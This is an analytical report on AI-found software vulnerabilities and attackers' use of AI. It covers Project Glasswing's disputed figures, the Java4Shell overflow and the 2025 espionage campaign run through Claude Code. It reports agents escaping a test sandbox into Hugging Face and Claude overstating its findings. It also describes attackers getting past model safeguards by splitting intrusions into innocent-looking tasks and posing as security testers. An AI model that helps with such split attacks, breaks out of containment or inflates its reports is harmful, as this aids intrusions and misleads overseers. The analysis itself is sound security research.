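Firefox is the best-documented case of an organisation repairing its own code. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, so the earlier total was below 28. Yet Opus 4.6 had produced 112 correct bug reports about Firefox. Most of these presumably described bugs that had no effect on security, or that Mozilla dealt with in other releases. So even if a model's bug reports are all correct, far fewer of them may describe vulnerabilities.

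Anthropic's own search covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. Many of the flaws it found are familiar types. A minor one in the smart-card software OpenSC closely resembles the user-name flaw, because the program copied data into a 32-byte buffer without limiting its length. Other flaws involve no memory error, such as one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have allowed an attacker to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

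By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate findings in these projects, and Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Many maintainers were already overloaded, partly with worthless AI-generated reports from other people. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. When maintainers fixed a high- or critical-severity flaw, they took two weeks on average.

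### What the figures count

The totals quoted since then for Glasswing vary widely, and most of the disagreement about the project comes from comparing figures that count different things. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its open-source findings, last updated on 2 November, and defines the terms in a glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026). VulnCheck keeps its own count, which it published a week later in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The partners' total comes from Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

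| Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws that Claude models produced in open-source software, before any human check | Anthropic |
| 6,376 | Candidate findings that outside security firms reviewed | Anthropic |
| 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms considered real (94.2%) | Anthropic |
| 7,349 | Ledger entries, for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report | Anthropic |
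| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers | Anthropic |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a fix | Anthropic |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed | VulnCheck |
| 442 | CVE records for flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic | VulnCheck |
| 129,000 | Flaws that Glasswing partners verified from April to July | Some of the partners, in a survey |

The 94.2% is a true-positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that proved real. Six outside firms working for Anthropic reproduce and judge each flaw. The rate includes correct findings that don't make anyone safer, such as flaws that someone else has already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach them.

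The firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the sample was not random, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that the model rates as high or critical. In May there were 6,202 of these, 27% of all candidates, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. The firms have judged at least 6,009 of the reviewed candidates to be real. If the same rate held for all 37,966, about 35,800 would be real flaws, but there is no good reason to assume that it does. The evidence may be stronger for findings rated as severe, in which case the rest would contain more mistakes. The bias could also run the other way, and nobody knows how many of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real.

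The rate also excludes most of the reports that maintainers receive. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) went directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Anthropic gives no true-positive rate for this group and warns that it may include false reports. Up to about 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed had not yet gone to maintainers. Some are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

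Evidence on the accuracy of the model's severity ratings is mixed. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In a larger sample from May, reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the findings rated high or critical were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use the software.

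The number of CVE records is a poor measure of fixes, because maintainers often repair a flaw without requesting a number and a single finding can get more than one. VulnCheck's count of 442 is larger than the 230 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard, probably because VulnCheck also searches advisories and Linux code changes for any credit to Anthropic. VulnCheck points out that the 442 are only about 0.5% of the 93,450 records published in 2026 by then. That share is a poor guide to their importance, since a flaw in a minor plug-in counts as much as one in OpenSSL.

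The partners' count of 129,000 verified flaws is far larger than any other figure in the table, and outsiders can't check it. It exceeds the number of CVE records published worldwide in 2026 up to early November, so a large part of these flaws can't have a record. Many are presumably in cloud services or internal software, whose flaws seldom get one. Anthropic separately counts 5,500 verified flaws from open-source scanning, and about a quarter of the flaws in the two groups combined are rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. That estimate is doubtful because partners with a lot to report may be more likely to answer. "Verified" means only that someone confirmed the flaw, and the total doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed.

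### The dispute with VulnCheck

Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's study of exploited flaws, has tracked Glasswing since April and in June found only 27 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger is supposed to make the company's claims checkable while the flaws are still secret. Each entry starts as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the vulnerability report. The report can't be reconstructed from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed. The name of the affected project and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

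By November the ledger had 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217 as the whole project's total number of fixes.

Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 fixes for the same open-source reports, while its public ledger lists 217. The gap has grown since September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Part of it might come from entries that stay marked as "disclosed" until their details become public, but Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the difference. Garrity suspected in September that the company had prepared the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little. Because the ledger leaves out about two thirds of the known fixes, outsiders can't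 use it to check much.

Even the higher figure is only 12% of the reports, though many of those were recent. The 1,596 reports that had reached maintainers by late May are a fairer test, since the 90 days for all of them had passed by November. Even if all 629 fixes were for these early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known fix after more than five months. Some were surely mistaken, because most had gone out without review, and Anthropic misses some silent fixes. But Anthropic's first explanation in May, that the reports were still new, no longer accounts for much of the low fix rate.

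VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which Garrity took as confirmation of an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else already knew of the flaw, the entry counts as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawn entries for all reasons combined. The duplicates therefore suggest that many copies of the model had been finding the same flaws, despite starting from different files. They make up 23% of the ledger, which is a better comparison than VulnCheck's 4.4% of all candidates, because nobody has checked most candidates for duplicates. They don't contradict the true-positive rate, since a flaw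 found twice is still real, but they do mean that some of the 37,966 candidates describe the same flaws.

Other evidence better supports the warning about delay. In September, Garrity found 18 published entries for flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Those cases ended well, but an attacker could just as easily have found the flaws first. VulnCheck has evidence of attacks on only two of its 442, though it can't know about attacks that nobody noticed.

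A more basic problem with VulnCheck's count is that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It leaves out flaws that partners find and fix in their own products, as well as Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox, except for any that Anthropic reported. Mozilla's total for a single version of Firefox is already larger than VulnCheck's total for Project Glasswing. Companies can also fix flaws more easily than volunteers can, because they can assign paid staff to code they control and don't need to coordinate disclosure with anyone else. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

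This reply shows that 217 can't be the total effect of Glasswing, but the total is still unclear because Anthropic has published how many flaws the partners verified and no comparable number of fixes. Anthropic sells the model, so it has as much commercial reason as VulnCheck to favour its own reading. A count of the partners' fixes, even without details of the flaws, would do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about the ledger.

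In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and offered open-source projects regular free scans through a new service called OSS Scanner. Projects have to sign up, so maintainers who are already overloaded can stay out. Those who join no longer have to wait for outside security firms to check the reports, but they have to check them themselves, and curl has already rejected more than half of the scanner reports it has published.

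## Java4Shell and the cost of finding a flaw

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free model use for Project Glasswing. In autumn 2026, Calif, a California security start-up, spent less than $200 on models to find a flaw that prompted an urgent warning from the US government. The flaw, CVE-2026-114938, is in the software that runs programs written in Java, a language common in banking, aviation and telecommunications. Calif published it on 17 November under the name Java4Shell. According to Calif's *Java4Shell*, its researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and had a first working exploit two hours later.

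*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Luong was checking Java's source code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a GPT-6 model for cybersecurity. Both accounts may be right, since Codex is a program that runs a model.

### A miscounted length

Base64 represents any data, such as a photo or an encryption key, as plain text, using four characters for every three bytes. Login requests and file uploads often use it, so many servers decode Base64 data before verifying who sent it.

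Java is memory-safe, so a program written purely in Java could not have the user-name flaw. But OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs, contains parts that its developers wrote in C or directly in processor instructions, without that protection. One of these parts, a fast Base64 decoder for processors that can handle 64 bytes at once, has an error in its code for the last few characters. Given certain malformed text, the decoder subtracts too much from its count of the bytes still to be written, and the count becomes negative. It then writes 64 bytes where only two fit, and the other 62 overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. Java rejects the text as invalid only after this has happened.

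The decoder has been in Java 17 since January 2023, according to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026). It runs only on fairly recent Intel and AMD processors, mostly those in servers. ARM machines and the standard versions of Java 8 and 11 are not affected. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out cloud servers with the affected processors, so these limits exclude fewer machines than they might seem to.

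Few programs decode enough Base64 to need the fast version, but everyone who installed Java 17 got it. Calif suggests using AI to find and delete such features. Someone would still have to check that nothing else depends on the deleted code, which Calif admits is harder than it sounds.

### Why the scores differ

*Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (Condon, 2026) describes how VulnCheck reproduced the flaw. If an attacker can get text to the faulty decoder, crashing Java is trivial. Taking control is much harder, because the attacker has to influence what is next to the buffer and get around a defence that randomises memory addresses. How to do either depends on the application, so there is no universal exploit.

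Calif took control of six widely used products without a password, all in their default settings. The six include Keycloak, which handles logins for other systems, and Jenkins, which companies use to build their software. Calif also took control of five more products, but needed an account to do so. Another researcher, samczsun, showed that a malicious server can also take over a Java program that connects to it.

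Calif's Bruce Dang told the *New York Times* that "all major companies" would be affected, Landymore reports. But Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo told Otto that not every Java application is vulnerable and that attackers have to deal with particular hardware and settings, though he thought they clearly could do so.

Calif gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.2, which is critical, while Oracle, which publishes its own versions of Java, gave it 8.1, which is high. Most of the gap comes from their using different versions of CVSS. Oracle used version 3.1, in which a flaw that gives any stranger on the network full control scores 9.8 if the attack is easy and 8.1 if it is hard. Calif used version 4.0, which lowers the score much less for difficulty and gives the same two cases 9.3 and 9.2. The two organisations therefore probably agreed that the flaw is very harmful and hard to exploit.

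### What happened after publication

Calif posted its account 13 minutes after the fixed versions came out. The account gave the cause and an input that triggers the error, but Calif held back its exploits for particular products until users had had time to upgrade. This may have protected users for less time than Calif hoped, because two hours after the fix, VulnCheck was offering its customers a full exploit of its own. Those customers are mostly defenders, but a capable attacker could presumably have worked almost as fast.

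CISA urged organisations to patch immediately (The Hacker News, *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw*, 2026). It also told them to look for copies of Java bundled in other companies' products and to start with internet-facing systems (Greig, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, 2026). Oracle's fix came in an update that covered 652 flaws across its products. Anyone who couldn't install it could switch off the fast decoder, which stopped the overflow in VulnCheck's tests.

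On 19 November, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported probing and attempted attacks but no confirmed break-in. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users' machines, still saw no mass exploitation at the end of the month. Between 25 and 29 November, about 16,000 machines with its latest detection rule together reported one matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. The firm's public tracker showed 20 to 35 attacking addresses a day over the same period, perhaps because some machines still had an older, looser rule. CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws by 27 November. A careful attack on a single server could easily have escaped this monitoring.

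Condon complained that thousands of organisations were making an expensive emergency effort over a flaw with "high drama, and comparatively low exploitability". The lack of known break-ins so far supports her, although the rush to patch may partly explain it. She also expected attackers to eventually find ways into specific applications.

Other people had come across the bug before Calif reported it. On 9 June a user of Temurin, a packaged version of OpenJDK, publicly reported unexplained crashes. A developer whom Oracle also credits traced the cause on 8 September, and Calif reported the flaw to Oracle on 24 October. Luong may not have known about any of this, but an attacker could have read the June report and taken it as a hint about where to look. Luong also spent the hour on a bug that had already caused crashes in ordinary use, so that time may be a poor guide to how long it takes to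 find a better-hidden one.

### The PHP flaws of October

Java4Shell was Calif's second find of this kind in about a month. In October, the firm published PHP2Shell, a group of flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other websites. It had also used AI to find and exploit those flaws. Calif says it turned to Java because many people didn't know what PHP was.

Condon similarly judged that the PHP flaws were real and present in a very large number of systems, but that taking control through them took a lot of work. CrowdSec also mentions Ruby2Shell, a flaw in the language Ruby that became public in the same week as Java4Shell. Finds in three major languages within two months make it less likely that Java4Shell was found by luck, though only the PHP and Java finds are known to be Calif's work with AI.

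### How much skill the finders needed

Greg Otto, who reported on Java4Shell for the news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience but wondered whether he could find a vulnerability himself. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding one in six hours with two free models. It was in WPIDE, a plugin that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use to manage files and edit code. Otto sent his report to a third party, which confirmed the flaw within 24 hours. The vulnerability is numbered CVE-2026-124251.

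One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose a target. He wanted software that people used but that thousands of experts had not already searched for flaws, which ruled out Linux. The model suggested plugins that handle files. It then gave him instructions on what to install and what to search for, which he followed without knowing what many of the terms meant.

The flaw he found is a cross-site request forgery. If the owner of a WordPress site is logged in and opens an attacker's web page in another tab, that page can make the owner's browser send a command to the site. The site carries it out because it seems to come from the owner. Sites normally prevent this by requiring a token that only their own pages contain. CyberScoop calls the flaw critical in its summary, but the attack works only if a logged-in administrator is tricked, and Otto doubted that it would be the next PHP2Shell.

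This kind of flaw suits a beginner because a missing token check is a familiar mistake and a model can explain what the check should look like. Otto also edits a cybersecurity publication, so he was not quite an outsider, and he knew that someone would check his report. A person who cannot tell a real flaw from a convincing mistake can still send a report, but the recipient then has to work out whether the flaw is real.

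The three hours and the $200 don't include the preparation by Luong and Calif. A few months before his search, Luong had studied how Android's version of the Java runtime arranges memory while working on a phone exploit. In July he co-wrote an article with two others on Calif's blog about hacking Chrome with AI. The firm also developed methods for exploiting Java4Shell before giving them to agents, which then built most of the later exploits almost on their own.

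The first exploit wasn't reliable enough either. Calif gave the job of improving it to Jenish Rakholiya, an engineer who had joined about a month before and knew little about Java's internals. *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Rakholiya needed three or four days, and that the work would have taken weeks without AI. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic explained unfamiliar parts of Java to him and helped him work out why his attempts failed. Rakholiya thinks that people who already have professional skills gain the most from these tools. His case fits that view, since he already worked in security and the models made up for what he didn't know about Java. But the estimate of weeks without AI comes from one engineer.

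HashKitten, a researcher whose case falls between these, spent ten hours looking for a zero-day in WordPress with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *How to use Codex for Bug Bounty research* (Pwnii, 2026) credits a structured, multi-agent workflow. Pwnii then gave the same model two training exercises without telling it what type of flaw to look for. It solved one in under four minutes and the other in 74 seconds. But such exercises always contain a flaw, so they leave out a large part of the difficulty of looking for one in real software.

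Otto concluded that for many types of bug "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". He is probably close to right about missing checks in plugins. For flaws like Java4Shell, an expert still seems to help a lot in choosing where to look and in turning a crash into control. However, the agents' work on Calif's later exploits suggests that this advantage is shrinking.

### Counting the searches that fail

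Calif's $200 is the cost of one successful search. The average cost of finding a flaw is the total cost of all searches, including those that found nothing, divided by the number of flaws found. At $200 a search, that average is $200 if every search succeeds, $2,000 if one in ten does and $20,000 if one in a hundred does. Calif's figure alone isn't enough to calculate the average because it doesn't include the success rate.

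Publicity makes the problem worse. If 100 people each spend $200 searching well-known software and one of them finds a flaw, journalists report that finding it cost $200 and don't mention the $19,800 the others spent.

Some of the earlier projects did include failed attempts in their costs. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost about $20 each, so reporting only a run that found the 27-year-old flaw would understate the cost of the whole search about a thousandfold. Averaged over everything it found, the search cost several hundred dollars per finding, excluding the cost of checking them. The two Firefox exploits by Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $2,000 each, and the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge cost about $5,000 per flaw. These averages can't be compared directly, because the models, targets and definitions of success differ, but each is at least several times the cost of a single attempt.

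More recently, according to Antipov, researchers at the security firm Forescout used publicly available models to confirm 99 flaws in 90 hours, 66 of them new. That is one new flaw every 82 minutes, and the team estimated that the same work would have taken about nine months without AI. This total is better evidence than one lucky hour, provided that the 90 hours include the searches that found nothing. Antipov does not say how many of those there were or what the models cost.

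The bill for the models also leaves out people's time. If a security engineer costs $100 an hour, Luong's three hours cost more than the models, and Rakholiya's three or four days cost between $2,400 and $3,200.

With all of this included, a serious flaw in well-examined software probably costs thousands of dollars to find and exploit, perhaps tens of thousands. That is still cheap for a criminal gang, let alone a government. A failed search is wasted money for an attacker, but it gives a defender weak evidence that an attacker with the same model would fail too.

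## Attackers' use of AI and the record of exploitation

If a criminal gang can use AI to find and exploit a serious flaw for a few thousand dollars, it has good reason to try. It is hard to establish how many gangs have tried and how often they succeeded. Attackers rarely publish their methods, and someone who finds an intruder's program on a server usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what customers ask their models to do, and from security firms that track which flaws attackers use.

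### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

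The attackers had built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to be testing defences for security firms. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by value. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Most of the tools were open-source ones that security testers also use.

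Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It infers this from the number and speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than anyone could type them. But the company doesn't define a unit of work, and the percentage depends on which unit is used. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share was only 3% or 4% of the time, but it would be a much larger share of the decisions, because people picked every target and approved the important steps.

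Claude also made mistakes. It often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check its results, much as maintainers have to check candidate findings, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false claim probably wastes less of an attacker's time than a maintainer's, since trying a bad password takes a second, but failed logins have long been a sign of an intruder.

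Many security specialists were unconvinced. Reports on intrusions normally list indicators of compromise so that other organisations can search their logs for the same traces, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. He also suggested that the model's unreliability might explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont also complained about the missing indicators, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

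LeCun's remark is about Anthropic's motives, not whether the attacks happened. The missing indicators are a better objection, because without them outsiders can't check the number of victims or the link to China. Anthropic's evidence about Claude's part is stronger, since the company had records of what the attackers asked and what the model did. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry for the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's account and so adds little independent support.

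### Attacks reported in 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Several well-known cybercriminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It targeted a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, and they fixed it.

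Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attacks. The criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The script was full of explanatory comments like those in a tutorial, had textbook formatting and included a CVSS score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have done that and then asked a model to write the code.

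Google also argues that the flaw is the kind a language model is good at finding. The developers had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. A fuzzer would miss this, but a model reading the code could notice it, as could a careful person. AI probably helped with the discovery, though nobody outside the group knows how much.

Google also described how state-backed hackers use AI models. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test proofs of concept. A group that Google suspects of links to China used AI agents to look for weak points at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. But the most common uses were research and troubleshooting, as they are for ordinary customers.

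Some malware now contains text or code generated by a model, or queries a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and uses the reply to decide where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no copies in its app store. LONGSTREAM, which Google links to suspected Russian attackers, includes a lot of harmless code, probably generated by a model, that serves to hide the program's purpose. For example, it checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Such padding could also make it harder for systems such as Project Ire to find the few functions that matter.

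Later reports describe attacks with less human involvement. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who took over a cloud resource and used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The 16 November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one such system wrote and launched exploits in real attacks. It did this without human input, and the flaws already had patches, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). In the 2025 campaign, a person had still approved each exploitation. The use of patched flaws also fits the concern that AI makes it easier to turn a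 published fix into an attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they included Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations, an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic argues in the report that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill over lone criminals. The undergraduates are a good example of this if their exploits worked as well as a state's. But Anthropic also said, in a statement quoted by the American radio station WDBO, that its cases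 "aren't typical misuse".

A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that about two thirds of these accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The sample shows what the people Anthropic caught were trying to do, but not how often they succeeded. It also leaves out anyone who escaped notice, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines, where no AI company could watch.

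John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI in some way. If he is right, counting the attacks that involve AI will soon not be very informative. It is more useful to measure whether attackers are exploiting more flaws, or exploiting them sooner.

### VulnCheck's study of exploited flaws

VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026 found little sign of a surge. Garrity added a list of AI-found flaws from a research initiative at Berkeley to his own list of CVE records that credit Anthropic. The combined list contained 1,061 flaws. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. VulnCheck saw four of the 14 used against its own bait machines. The affected products included Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing system Ghost.

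The number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10% from the previous six months, while CVE records rose by 45%. So the ratio of exploited flaws to new records fell, continuing a decline from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Around 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Garrity concluded that AI discovery of flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", and that its effect so far was "real but modest". He thought giving defenders better models would help them more than it helped attackers.

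The study is useful evidence about flaws that researchers found with AI and reported, but much weaker evidence about attackers' own use of AI. If a gang uses a model to find a zero-day and then exploits it, nobody lists the flaw as an AI discovery. It is recorded as an ordinary exploited flaw, and only if someone notices the attack. The Google zero-day became known as an AI case only because the attackers left the model's comments in the script.

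Even when a flaw is reported, it can be unclear whether AI helped find it, because researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI. The "all flaws" group therefore also contains AI discoveries. If many of these are missing from the 1,061, the comparison of the two rates is partly between AI-found flaws and other AI-found flaws.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in six months (495) divided by the number of CVE records published in the same period (about 35,000, as implied by VulnCheck's figures). Of the added flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. Excluding them lowers the share to about 1.0%, and counting only the 200 or so flaws attacked within 31 days lowers it to about 0.6%.

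Attackers may have exploited AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other recent ones. That wouldn't be surprising, because people searching with AI often choose widely used software, which attackers also prefer. But the difference could easily be due to chance. At a rate of 1.0%, one would expect 10 or 11 exploited flaws among 1,061, and there were 14. The data make a very large difference unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

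The study's timing also limits its findings, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published, and several of the main bug-finding systems were new. Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak arrived in May, as The Next Web points out. If one of them found a flaw that was published in mid-May, evidence of exploitation had about six weeks to appear in the study, while the median time for exploited flaws was 80 days. Some of the 1,047 AI-found flaws with no known attacks will therefore probably be reclassified as exploited.

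The record of exploitation also depends on which systems are closely monitored. Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Content management systems, the software that runs blogs, news sites and other websites, accounted for a third of the list. Attackers do often target these systems, but some of that share probably reflects how closely the two firms watch WordPress. An attack on a rarely monitored industrial system is much less likely to be recorded.

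A constant exploitation rate is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still grows as AI finds more. At 1.3%, 1,000 AI-found flaws would include 13 that attackers exploit, and 10,000 would include 130. Whether the rate would stay constant depends on what limits attackers.

*AI Hype vs. Reality*, by another security firm, Recorded Future, argues that attackers don't use most of the flaws already available to them. It found 446 exploited flaws in 2025, when organisations disclosed nearly 50,000. Attackers want flaws that affect many machines, work reliably and justify the effort of writing an exploit. On this view, finding more flaws makes little difference to them. But AI also reduces the effort of writing exploits, which weakens the argument. Attackers may use a flaw that wasn't worth a week of an expert's time if a model can write the exploit in an hour. Recorded Future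 expects this to happen for some flaws, although it thought the models were still most useful to people who already had the skills.

### Are attackers getting faster?

VulnCheck reports that the median time from the publication of a CVE record to known exploitation fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This median can fall even if every attacker works at the same speed. When vendors publish far more new flaws, more of the flaws available to attackers are recent, so the median age of exploited flaws goes down, just as a country's median age goes down when it has more births.

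VulnCheck's chart shows the number of exploited flaws by age. It includes 495 flaws from 2026 and another 884 that appear to be the 2025 total, since their proportions match the other 2025 results.

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
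| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share that attackers used within 31 days of publication, or before it, hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Much of the fall in the median therefore comes from a smaller share of flaws more than a year old, as one would expect after a jump in new records.

The second row could be more important because it covers the month after publication, when a model that can turn a fix into an exploit would help an attacker most. In six months of 2026, attackers began using 75 flaws within that window, compared with 80 in all of 2025. But part of the increase may come from faster record-keeping. If a CVE record comes out sooner, an attack that would have preceded it now follows it. VulnCheck published records for 34 of the 495 flaws, partly to get them out early.

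Other firms' figures differ, mainly because they count different things. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and only 82 on CISA's list. VulnCheck's total of 495 is about twice the first figure and six times the second. Rapid7 counted 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter, roughly the same as before. Attackers could use 62% of them without stolen passwords or any action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier. Recorded Future cites other trackers' estimates that the median time to exploitation is now hours. These estimates presumably leave out most of the old flaws in VulnCheck's data, so they can't be compared with the 80 days.

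Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, went further and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws that people find. This doesn't necessarily contradict VulnCheck, whose data end in June, only two or three months after the new systems arrived.

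### The Drupal flaw of November

In early November, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it credited Anthropic with finding. Less than two weeks later, attackers were taking over websites using another flaw the company had found.

Drupal is open-source software for running websites, and its users include government agencies, universities and news organisations. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, found a flaw in the script that sets up a new Drupal site. The script stays on the server after installation, and under certain conditions a stranger could use it to try to reinstall a running site and so take control of it. The flaw, CVE-2026-132165, is a missing check on who may perform an important action, like the administrator's page that opens without a password.

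Drupal released fixes on 18 November 2026 and knew of no attacks at the time. *Critical Drupal installer flaw under active attack (CVE-2026-132165)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Drupal's security team later found that attackers had exploited the flaw on live sites as early as 19:00 UTC on 19 November, about a day after the fixes. News reports that day still said there were no known attacks. *Drupal Core Installer Flaw Added to CISA’s Exploited List* (KBY Technologies, 2026) notes that the reports also disagreed about whether exploit code already existed.

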